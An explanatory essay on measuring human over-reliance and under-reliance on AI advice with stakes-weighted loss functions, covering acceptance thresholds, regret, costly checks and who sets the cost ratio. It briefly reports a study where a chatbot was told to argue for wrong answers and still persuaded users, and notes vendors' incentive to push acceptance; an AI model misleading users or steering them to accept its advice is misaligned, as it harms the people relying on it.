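# Stakes-Weighted Loss Functions for Over-Reliance and Under-Reliance on AI Advice

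## The two ways of misusing AI advice, and why counting them is not enough

A stakes-weighted loss function measures how well people use advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system by adding up their mistakes, each weighted by how serious its consequences are. A doctor reading an automated diagnosis or a programmer considering a suggested piece of code can make two kinds of mistakes. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Researchers usually report these errors as rates, which count every mistake equally. A rate is a good summary when the two errors have about equally serious consequences, but they rarely do.

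Much of the experimental work borrows its design from research on human advice, where one person (the "judge") makes a decision after hearing from another (the "advisor"). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that studies using an AI system as the advisor surged around 2020.

### Belief and reliance

The reliability of advice is the true probability that it is right in a given kind of case. The user's belief is the probability the user assigns to the advice being right, and "trust" on its own means this belief. A belief is calibrated if it matches how often the advice is right. For example, across the many cases where a calibrated user puts the chance at 70%, the advice is right about 70% of the time.

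Calibration alone does not make a belief useful. Suppose a system is right in 95% of routine cases and 65% of unusual ones, and the two are equally common. A user who believes "80%" every time is calibrated but cannot tell when to be careful. This user's trust lacks resolution, which Lee and See (2004) define in *Trust in Automation*, a review of several decades of research, as how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability.

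Reliance is what the user does with the advice, whatever the user thinks of it. Lee and See borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act as far as circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, so their use of the word covers more than a probability. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves.

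In practice, people's reliance on AI can differ from their beliefs about it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants' trust in the system had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gave hallucinations (confident false statements), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics as reasons for distrusting AI systems, yet relied on them heavily. The study attributes this reliance to the social ease of asking a machine. Its findings come from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so they are better evidence that a gap between belief and reliance exists than of its size.

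People can also rely on AI advice regardless of how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Outside a laboratory, people often learn the correct answer months later or never, so the result without feedback is probably more relevant.

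### From misuse and disuse to errors of reliance

The idea of two opposite errors is older than current AI. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation or using it too little. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often choose the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, and the alarm sounds by mistake in one check out of fifty, operators will hear about twenty false alarms for every real one, so ignoring the alarm is a predictable response to its design.

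Lee and See illustrate both errors with cases from industry. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as the aircraft crashed. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, then ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the gains the equipment might have brought. It would be odd to count the plane crash and the paper mill case as one error each, because the harms are so different.

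Researchers who study AI advice have measured both kinds of misuse by counting how often participants accept wrong advice or reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that ten use this test in its plain form. In ten others, the participant answers first, sees the advice and answers again, and the researchers look only at cases where the advice conflicts with the first answer. This excludes cases where the participant already had the same wrong answer as the system, which the plain test would count as over-reliance. The remaining two experiments examine whether the system's influence on the person did good or harm.

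Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the common definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on how the advice turned out. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome happened to be bad. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which the system gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same decision on the same information counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Similarly, if a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, following the system is clearly sensible, yet under the common definition it is inappropriate whenever the system errs.

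*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a recurring contradiction in experiments. People with AI help perform worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, but most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Counting outcomes can mislead even when a person follows the best policy. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a person is right in 60, and the person has no way of spotting the system's mistakes, the best policy is to accept everything, yet it produces ten cases of "over-reliance" and none of under-reliance.

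Fok and Weld propose grading the user's strategy. Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts advice from a system that they should expect to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. Given the information available, over-reliance is accepting advice when the user would have done better to reject it, and under-reliance is rejecting advice when the user would have done better to accept it. Fok and Weld take "better" to mean more likely to have the correct answer. That definition is too narrow when one error does more harm than the other, because accepting advice that is probably right can still be the worse choice. "Better" then has to mean a lower expected loss.

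### Equal counts, unequal costs

In an invented example, one AI adviser recommends films and another recommends drug doses to nurses. Each gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and its users accept ten of the wrong ones and reject ten of the right ones. Watching a bad film or missing a good one counts as a loss of one unit, roughly a dull evening. A nurse who rejects a correct dose also loses one unit, in the time it takes to look the dose up. A nurse who gives a wrong dose may injure the patient, which counts as a loss of 50 units, if anything an underestimate. Any large gap between the two nursing losses would make the nurses' total loss much larger than the film users', even though both groups make the same number of each error.

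| | Film adviser | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Right advice rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of accepting wrong advice | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of rejecting right advice | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost | 20 | 510 |

Now suppose the nurses become warier, so that they accept only 2 of the wrong doses but reject 30 of the right ones. Their errors rise from 20 to 32, but the total loss falls from 510 to 130.

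Published rates invite the same misreading. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams who answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice and let wrong advice mislead them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out correct, and the paper recommends that designers target under-reliance. For question answering this is reasonable, since either mistake leaves the team with a wrong answer. In a setting where accepting wrong advice costs four times as much, the conclusion could flip: 1.7 times 4 is 6.8, well above 3.9. (Even that comparison is loose, because the two percentages have different denominators.)

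Ibrahim and colleagues list the sum and the ratio among the methods researchers use to combine both errors into a single figure. A plain sum gives each error equal weight. Reporting only one error in effect gives the other zero weight, and this may be common, since Raees and Papangelis found over-reliance measured in 13 of their 22 studies and under-reliance in eight.

A count also doesn't show how bad each decision was. Guo and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no measure scores two people the same if both wrongly followed the system, even if it was about as likely as the first person to be right and far less likely than the second. They measure lost payoff instead.

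Trust scores don't measure either kind of misuse. The film-goers and the nurses could all rate their adviser five out of seven, and the ratings would not show which advice they took or what happened afterwards. Choosing a design by user preference can even lead a developer to ship the one that encourages the more dangerous mistake. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan four mock-up chatbots with identical health content in different voices. The workers' favourite told stories in the voice of a fellow worker, and they often trusted it when it was wrong. Their least favourite spoke as the health department, but it was the one that prompted them to stop and cross-check.

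### A referral priced at 4 to 1

In a worked example, a primary care clinician sees a patient with an unclear complaint, and an AI system advises that the patient does not need a specialist. If the clinician accepts this advice and it is wrong, a patient who needed a specialist goes home without seeing one, which counts as a loss of 4 units. If the clinician rejects the advice and it is right, a specialist spends an appointment on someone who did not need it, which counts as a loss of 1 unit. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice both have zero loss.

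The cost ratio is the loss from accepting wrong advice divided by the loss from rejecting right advice. If those losses are 4 units and 1 unit, twenty errors split evenly between the two kinds produce a total loss of 50 units. Fifteen wrong acceptances and five wrong rejections produce 65, and the opposite split produces 35. The ratio also determines the acceptance threshold. When the probability that the advice is right exceeds this threshold, accepting it has the lower expected loss.

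Which error does more harm depends on what the system advises. Had it recommended a referral, accepting wrong advice would waste an appointment and rejecting right advice would leave a sick patient without a specialist, so the ratio would probably reverse. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that over-reliance is generally the more harmful error in health work, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This argument takes care without the chatbot as the baseline, so it is convincing where that care is decent and much less convincing where it is poor. Their paper lists a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, among the harms that can follow when guidance is unclear or late. For such a patient, rejecting a correct instruction to refer is the more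 harmful error.

The example also assumes that somebody can eventually find out whether the advice was right, and that the aim stays fixed. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that work on calibrated trust depends on both assumptions, and that researchers have applied it where neither holds. They describe a hiker at a fork in fog, with a storm coming, who follows a system's recommendation of the shorter path. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Whether the advice was "right" depends on a goal that nobody had settled. A referral is closer to what Benk and Sokol call a small-world problem, where people can list the options and outcomes beforehand. Deciding whether to leave a marriage is not that kind of problem, and nobody could fill in a cost table for advice about it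 with much confidence.

Where the table can be filled in, it is a simple loss function, a rule that assigns a number to each combination of what the user did and what turned out to be true, with higher numbers for worse results. In the referral case the numbers are 4, 1, 0 and 0. An evaluator can use the function to compare two advisers, or one adviser with two different interfaces, by averaging the loss over many cases and preferring the lower average. A developer can also use it in training, adjusting the system so that the average loss falls. Evaluation requires a record of what users did and whether the advice was right. Training also requires some account of how users respond when the system changes, for instance when it words the same advice more cautiously. The loss values matter more in training too, since a developer who sets the ratio at 1 to 1 when the true figure is 4 to 1 tunes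 the system to make clinicians accept advice they should question.

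## Writing the cost table for one decision

The referral example used only two numbers, 4 and 1. Let Co be the cost of accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) and Cu the cost of rejecting right advice (under-reliance). The simplest table for a single decision contains these two costs and assigns zero to accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
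|---|---|---|
| The user accepts | 0 | Co (4 in the referral) |
| The user rejects | Cu (1 in the referral) | 0 |

### The threshold and the regret

Let r be the reliability of the advice. A user who accepts pays Co whenever the advice is wrong, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − r) × Co. The expected cost of rejecting is r × Cu. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − r) × Co is less than r × Cu, and rearranging gives the acceptance threshold:

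r > Co / (Co + Cu)

With costs of 4 and 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The clinician should follow the advice and send the patient home only if the advice is more than 80% likely to be right. Costs of 40 and 10 would give the same threshold, because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

Regret is the expected cost of the choice made minus the expected cost of the better choice. For a user who accepts below the threshold, it is (1 − r) × Co − r × Cu, which equals (Co + Cu) × (threshold − r). For a user who rejects above the threshold the sign flips, so one formula covers both mistakes:

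regret = (Co + Cu) × the distance between r and the threshold

| Reliability of the advice | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Better choice | Regret of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Reject | 1.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 | Reject | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Either | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Accept | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Accept | 0.75 |

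A clinician who accepts advice that is 79% reliable has over-relied on it, but the regret is only 0.05. Accepting advice that is 50% reliable produces thirty times as much regret. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case in which the person and the system are both guessing. Every acceptance rate then performs about equally badly, so distance from the "best" rate is meaningless.

Doctors have had this calculation since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating (recounted in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*). Their table has four utilities and no zeros. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the threshold as the net harm of treating a healthy person, divided by the sum of that harm and the net benefit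 of treating a sick one. Only differences within a column matter, so Co and Cu are net costs, and the zeros are a choice of baseline.

The baseline can be easy to get wrong. The referral table assigns no cost to the specialist's time when the patient needs a specialist. Suppose the clinic wants to assign a cost of 1 to every appointment, needed or not. Rejecting wrong advice now costs 1, the net cost of accepting it falls from 4 to 3, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75. If the original 4 was already net of the appointment, this change would count the appointment twice.

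### What the user would have done alone

A user who rejects advice falls back on their own answer, which may also be wrong, but the simple table assumes that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer. Accepting wrong advice therefore does harm only when the user would have been right without it, and rejecting right advice does harm only when the user's own answer is wrong.

Suppose the system advises against a referral for 100 patients, and the clinician forms an opinion on each of them before seeing the advice.

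| Patients | The advice | The clinician alone | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | Right | Nothing |
| 15 | Right | Wrong (would refer) | Rejecting costs 1 |
| 5 | Wrong | Right (would refer) | Accepting costs 4 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Nothing |

The system is right for 85 patients and the clinician for 75, and 85% is above the 80% threshold, so the simple rule would have the clinician accept. But a clinician who always accepts loses 5 × 4 = 20 units, while one who always keeps their own answer loses 15 × 1 = 15. Rejecting is therefore correct, even though cases where only the system is right are three times as common as cases where only the clinician is right.

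The threshold of 0.8 is still correct, but it was a mistake to compare it with the system's overall accuracy, because the clinician only has a choice to make about the 20 patients where the clinician and the system disagree. The advice is right for 15 of those 20, or 75%, which is below the threshold. In general, accepting the advice has the lower expected cost when Cu times the probability that only the AI is right exceeds Co times the probability that only the user is right. With these numbers, accepting and rejecting tie when Co is three times Cu.

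*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred from cases where the user's first answer and the advice agree. Disagreement is also necessary for advice to improve an expert's judgement, as *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) notes. But when the two disagree, the expert spends time reconciling them. The expert spends this time whether or not they accept the advice, so it doesn't change the acceptance threshold, but it does affect whether the system should show the advice at all.

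A table of reliance errors can also miss most of the mistakes people make. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right, and they classify the image themselves when it is wrong. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Neither makes any reliance errors, so both have a reliance loss of zero, although Blake gets nearly half the images wrong. The table doesn't count these mistakes because Blake makes them only after correctly rejecting wrong advice.

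Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study a system that shortlists possible labels and makes an expert choose from the list. By their criterion, the system harms an expert who would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. If a longer list that contains the right label never makes the choice easier, this happens exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the list omits the right label. Designers can then estimate the harm from experts' unaided answers before anyone uses the system. Experiments cannot confirm the assumption about longer lists, but they can test a weaker one, under which the same data still give bounds on the harm.

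Straitouri and colleagues let the designer set a maximum rate of harm, and they find a trade-off between harm and accuracy. Unlike a penalty for each harm, a maximum counts harms only through their effect on accuracy until the rate reaches the limit, and then no gain in accuracy can justify more. This suits a hospital that has promised to keep harm to its doctors' decisions within an agreed rate, but it can rule out a system whose corrections would be worth far more than its harms.

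### The effort of answering alone

Clinicians who have not yet formed an opinion face a different choice, because working one out takes time. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes this effort in the table. A correct final decision adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts β, whoever made it. A user who solves the task alone also loses λ for the effort. The entries are gains, so higher is better.

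| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −β |
| Solve it alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let a be the probability that the user gets the right answer alone. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

r − (1 − r) × β ≥ a − (1 − a) × β − λ

Collecting terms gives r × (1 + β) ≥ a × (1 + β) − λ, and dividing by 1 + β gives the threshold:

r ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

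Here 1 + β is the full gap between a right and a wrong decision. The table below shows how the threshold rises with the penalty for a user who is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and whose effort costs half a unit (λ = 0.5). The last column gives the simple threshold for a cost ratio of β to 1.

| Penalty for error (β) | λ/(1 + β) | Threshold with effort and fallback | Simple threshold, Co/(Co + Cu) |
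|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.005 | 0.895 | 0.99 |

(The match at β = 4 is a coincidence of the numbers.)

As the penalty grows, the threshold for accepting advice approaches 1 in the simple table and 0.9, the user's own accuracy, in the table from Bansal and colleagues, which includes effort. In the simple table, the loss from rejecting advice never exceeds Cu, so when wrong advice would be catastrophic, the user should accept only advice that is almost certain to be right. In the table from Bansal and colleagues, a user who solves the task alone is still wrong 10% of the time and incurs the same penalty as for following wrong advice. At high stakes the effort is negligible compared with the penalty, so the user should go with whoever is more likely to be right. Requiring 99% reliability from the system would mean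 rejecting advice that is 95% reliable in favour of an answer that is 90% reliable.

The right table depends on what happens when the user rejects the advice. A clinician who rejects "no referral" sends the patient to a specialist, which is fairly safe and inexpensive, so the simple table is a good approximation. A nurse who rejects a suggested dose and calculates it herself may make an equally dangerous mistake, so her table must include her own accuracy. The formula also assumes that this accuracy is the same in every case, that the user is rational and that the system's stated confidence is reliable. The first assumption is the least realistic, since people are much better at some cases than others.

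*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward of 1 with a general reward γ, which makes the threshold a − λ/(γ + β). Holstein and colleagues stress that a rational, fully informed person may therefore accept advice from a system less accurate than they are, and they call this over-reliance. But if the user's effort is a real cost, the user has done nothing wrong. For example, checking every film recommendation against the reviews isn't worth the time. The case is different when a doctor saves the effort and a patient bears the risk. Whether accepting the less accurate advice counts as over-reliance depends on whose costs go into the table, which is part of deciding who sets the ratio.

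Holstein and colleagues propose paying people a bonus for correct answers they reach alone. A bonus of λ/a cancels the effort term exactly, so the person should accept the system's advice only if it is at least as accurate as they are. They tested bonuses on 180 people who classified distorted images with AI help. The maximum payout was £1.80 in every group. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they answered without the AI. The last group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only on images where the system's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved performance. The flat bonus led people to pursue the reward at the expense of performance, because it paid them to work alone even where the system was better.

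### Checking the advice

Accepting and rejecting are rarely the only options. The clinician could order a blood test, and a programmer could run the suggested code. If a check costs k and always shows whether the advice is right, a user who checks loses only k. Checking beats rejecting when k is less than r × Cu, and it beats accepting when k is less than (1 − r) × Co. At 4 to 1, a check that costs 0.2 is therefore worth making when reliability is between 20% and 95%. In this example, a user who makes the better choice without checking can expect to lose at most 0.8 units, which happens at the threshold, so a check that costs more than that is never worth making.

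Real checks make mistakes. De Rooij and colleagues analyze this problem in medicine, where an imperfect test splits the treatment threshold into a lower and an upper one. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one, because no test result would change the decision. Their formulas apply to advice if "sick" becomes "the advice is right" and "treat" becomes "accept". The table uses these formulas with the referral costs and a check that is correct 90% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong.

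| Check | Reject without checking below | Accept without checking above |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct, costs 0.2 | 20% | 95% |
| Correct 90% of the time, free | 31% | 97% |
| Correct 90% of the time, costs 0.2 | 46% | 92% |

So a check can be useless even when running it adds nothing to the loss. At 98% reliability, a warning from this check would be more likely to be false than correct, and although the 4 to 1 ratio favors caution, ignoring the warning still has the lower expected loss.

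Language models seem to find this difficult when they receive advice. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios where they could pay to test one of two collaborators before continuing. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 scenarios. The models made 108 unnecessary tests, 107 of them on the collaborator that was going to stay the same. The results refined the models' beliefs but could not change what they did next. Where six of the seven models tested needlessly, their expected total cost rose by only about 2.5%, from 10.009 to 10.262.

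In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. People probably overstate their diligence in such self-reports. Always verifying is the wrong policy when the stakes are low or checking takes a lot of time or effort. One participant's rule was much closer to the cost table. They were more likely to verify an answer the more an error would matter, the less they could judge it from their own knowledge and the more illogical it seemed. *PA-User* (2026) builds a similar rule into a simulated reader who has a limited amount of effort and can accept, verify or discard each item. It sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations. A reader whose stakes are all set to zero accepts everything.

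Designers can lower the cost of a check. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify. If an AI claims that a maze has an exit, a person must solve the maze to check the claim, but if the AI also draws the path, following it takes seconds. A list of the features that influenced a prediction doesn't make the prediction easier to verify. A drawn path can prove that the maze has an exit, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

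A second AI is an easy way to check the first, and teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* appear to have used one that way. They switched to the AI answer 82% of the time when two systems agreed on the correct answer and 45% when the systems disagreed. But when the systems agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of teams with a correct first guess abandoned it, compared with 1.7% overall. The figures in the table assume that the check's errors are independent of the system's, but two models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

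### Expected costs and actual costs

Once the table is finished, an evaluator can score users' choices by outcome or by expectation. Scoring by outcome records a loss of 4 whenever a user accepts wrong advice and 1 whenever a user rejects correct advice. Scoring by expectation records the regret of each choice, given how likely the advice was to be right when the user chose.

Outcome pricing is noisy and can penalize good decisions. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 pieces of advice that are 95% reliable, and both correctly accept all of them. Each can expect a total cost of 20, with a standard deviation of about 9, so one may easily finish ten units worse than the other through bad luck, even though both have zero regret. Outcome pricing can also reward bad decisions. One model in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* paid for a needless test, saw a success and then made the best choices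 available, which hid the earlier mistake.

Scoring decisions by expected loss removes the effect of luck, but the evaluator has to know how reliable the advice is. Suppose the evaluator believes the advice is 85% reliable when it is really 75% reliable. The evaluator would assign a regret of 0.25 units per case to a clinician who rejects the advice, although rejecting is correct, and no regret to one who accepts it, although accepting has a true regret of 0.25. The evaluator could detect the error from the outcomes, because after 100 cases accepting would have produced a loss of about 100 units instead of the expected 60.

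The expectation also depends on what information the evaluator thinks the user should have used. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs in snow. Trusting it on a ski slope is reasonable based on its average record, but an experienced photographer would take the snow into account and override it. The evaluator should penalize a user who ignored a visible warning sign but not one who had no such sign, and so needs to decide what was visible before calculating any regrets.

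The choice between the two scoring methods can change which system comes out ahead. Bansal and colleagues used hospital mortality data to compare an ordinary classifier with one trained for teamwork using their table of gains. The teamwork classifier did better, at 0.760 against 0.694, when each was scored by the probability it gave to the true answer wherever the user would accept its advice. It did worse, at 0.765 against 0.800, when the score counted only whether final decisions were right.

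*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a legal version of the problem. A hospital uses a system that detects tumours more accurately than doctors do, but the system misses one patient's operable tumour. Both sides agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital can argue that using the system was still the best policy. Both positions are reasonable, because the hospital is defending a policy and the patient's side is describing an injury. Expected cost is the better measure for judging whether users rely on advice sensibly, with total outcomes as a check on the reliability estimates, but it doesn't settle what the hospital owes the family.

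### Whether over-reliance is always the worse error

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that a health worker who rejects a correct answer only falls back on standard care, which amounts to setting Cu close to zero. But if Cu is zero, the threshold is 1, and workers should accept the advice only when it is certain to be right, which would rule out the chatbot altogether. Cu has to be whatever the patient loses when standard care gets the answer wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the workers as having limited training, minimal supervision and delayed access to experts, which suggests that this loss can be large.

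In the study's data, which chatbot has the lower loss depends heavily on the costs and on how often the advice is right. In scenarios where the official protocol conflicted with local conditions, workers said they would follow all of the wrong answers from the chatbot that spoke as a fellow worker, and they rejected 6.2% of its right ones. They said they would follow 7.1% of the wrong answers from the chatbot that spoke as the health department, and they rejected 11.1% of its right ones. With the study's equal numbers of right and wrong answers, rejecting right advice would have to cost about 19 times as much as accepting wrong advice before the fellow-worker chatbot had the lower loss.

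A chatbot in actual use would hopefully be right more often than half the time. If 95% of the answers were right and the workers behaved the same way, the friendly chatbot would produce about 5 wrong acceptances and 5.9 wrong rejections per 100 answers, and the official one about 0.4 and 10.5. At equal costs the two would tie. At 4 to 1 the official chatbot would be clearly better, and wherever a missed instruction did more harm than a wrong one, the friendly chatbot would win. (The study's differences in rejecting right advice were not statistically significant, so this shows how the answer can flip and is poor evidence for a particular chatbot.)

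With alarms, rejecting the advice is often the more serious mistake. The alarm described earlier, with about twenty false warnings for each real fault, is right roughly 5% of the time. Ignoring it is the better choice only if a missed fault is less than about 20 times as bad as a needless inspection. That is probably true for a jammed printer and certainly false for an aircraft engine. The harm from delay similarly affects medical decisions. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

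Which error is worse can even change within one disease. A treatment threshold of t implies that the costs of needless treatment and a missed case are in the ratio t to 1 − t, so thresholds from medical practice show what ratios doctors act on. De Rooij and colleagues report a South African study that inferred thresholds for treating tuberculosis in people with HIV from clinicians' responses to hypothetical cases. For a stable hospital patient, the threshold was 79.6%, which implies that needless treatment is about 3.9 times as bad as a missed case, almost exactly the ratio in the referral example. For an unstable patient, it was 3.4%, which implies that a missed case is about 28 times as bad as needless treatment. If an AI system recommended treatment, accepting wrong advice would therefore be worse than rejecting right advice for the stable patient, and the reverse would be true for the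 unstable one.

Doctors may also overestimate how bad it is to act wrongly. For pulmonary tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues found that thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment were around 2% to 3%, while doctors asked for a threshold gave 20% to 50%. One explanation they offer is that clinicians weigh a death caused by unjustified treatment more heavily than a death from untreated disease. People judging AI advice may do the same, since a wrong dose has an obvious culprit, while a death that occurs because a nurse ignored a correct warning looks like a death from the disease.

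## Deciding who sets the cost ratio, and how to obtain it

The referral example used costs of 4 for a missed patient and 1 for a wasted appointment, without specifying who chose them. In a real clinic, someone has to choose these numbers, and people with different stakes in the referral would choose different ones.

### One referral, several tables

Suppose again that the AI system advises against a specialist. The table shows invented but plausible costs for the people involved.

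| Who fills in the table | Cost of accepting wrong advice | Cost of rejecting right advice | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| A patient afraid of a missed illness | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| A doctor who expects blame for any missed illness | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| A doctor who expects blame for overruling the system | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| A vendor paid each time a clinician accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

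The patient compares an untreated illness with a lost afternoon. A patient who would lose a day's pay might choose 2 to 1. Both doctors fear liability, but it pushes them in opposite directions, depending on what they expect a court or an employer to blame them for.

For the vendor's row, suppose the vendor earns a fee of 0.5 units whenever a clinician accepts its advice and loses 1 unit of future business when the accepted advice is wrong. It earns no fee when a clinician rejects its advice, so accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice each cost it a net 0.5 units. If the fee rose to 1 unit, the threshold would fall to zero and the vendor would want clinicians to accept all its advice.

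If the advice is 85% reliable, the clinic, the vendor and the doctor afraid of overruling the system want to accept it, while the patient and the other doctor want the referral. Making the referral has a regret of 0.25 in the clinic's table, and refusing it has a regret of 0.5 in the patient's table.

### The candidates

Users have the strongest claim to set the ratio when they bear both costs. Someone choosing a film, for example, wastes their own evening whether they follow a bad recommendation or ignore a good one. The claim is weaker for a clinician, who decides for a patient, and for anyone who consults the system because they know too little to judge what a mistake would cost.

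The people affected by a decision bear its consequences, which is a good reason to let them set the cost ratio. But a patient has usually seen few missed illnesses, and may be frightened when asked. A needless referral also takes an appointment from someone further down the waiting list, whom neither the patient nor the doctor will meet. That person would give needless referrals more weight than the patient would.

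A profession can draw on thousands of cases to set a cost ratio, and sharing that ratio means two patients with the same complaint get the same treatment. But professional norms can be wrong, as when doctors wanted far more certainty before treating tuberculosis than the harms justified.

The deploying organisation, here the clinic, sees many errors of both kinds and knows how long the waiting list is. However, some costs fall outside its budget. A patient sent home in error may arrive at a hospital a year later, and the hospital then pays for the treatment.

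A developer who trains a system to minimise errors has to choose a cost ratio, because training needs a weight for each kind of error. Counting all errors equally sets the ratio at 1 to 1. Developers see how people use their systems in many places, but they don't work directly with patients, and a single ratio for all customers will be wrong for most of them. They may also share the vendor's incentives, and could steer users toward accepting the AI's advice. If a language model rates the stakes of each request, the ratio still depends on the developer's judgement, because the developer chose and instructed the model.

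A regulator can make a ratio binding and answer for it in public. A binding ratio would also stop clinics from quietly lowering their thresholds to save money. But regulators work slowly and can't write a rule for each of thousands of decisions. The South African tuberculosis study inferred very different thresholds for stable and unstable patients, so a single official ratio for that treatment would have been badly wrong for one group.

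The best arrangement for the referral is probably for the profession to estimate how often each error leads to harm, and for the people who bear the harms to say how bad they are. The clinic would combine these into a default ratio that takes the waiting list into account, and a patient could move the threshold within limits set by a regulator. The vendor would then train its system to this ratio instead of choosing its own.

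### When disagreeing with the system is costly

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker, such as a doctor, who is afraid of overruling an algorithm. A designer builds the algorithm to recommend either a safe or a risky action, and the decision-maker combines the recommendation with private information to choose. Both agree on the cost of each error, but the decision-maker bears an extra cost for an error made against the recommendation. The designer's loss excludes this extra cost because it doesn't harm the patient or the defendant.

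In the referral, sending the patient home is the risky action. Let D be the extra cost to the doctor of a needless referral made against the system's advice. Rejecting right advice then costs Cu + D, and the doctor's acceptance threshold becomes

Co / (Co + Cu + D)

With D at 1, this is 4/6, or 67%, as in the table. When the advice is 70% reliable, the doctor accepts it and has no regret under their own table. Under the clinic's table, the same choice has a regret of 0.5. An evaluator who let doctors supply the costs would therefore find no over-reliance.

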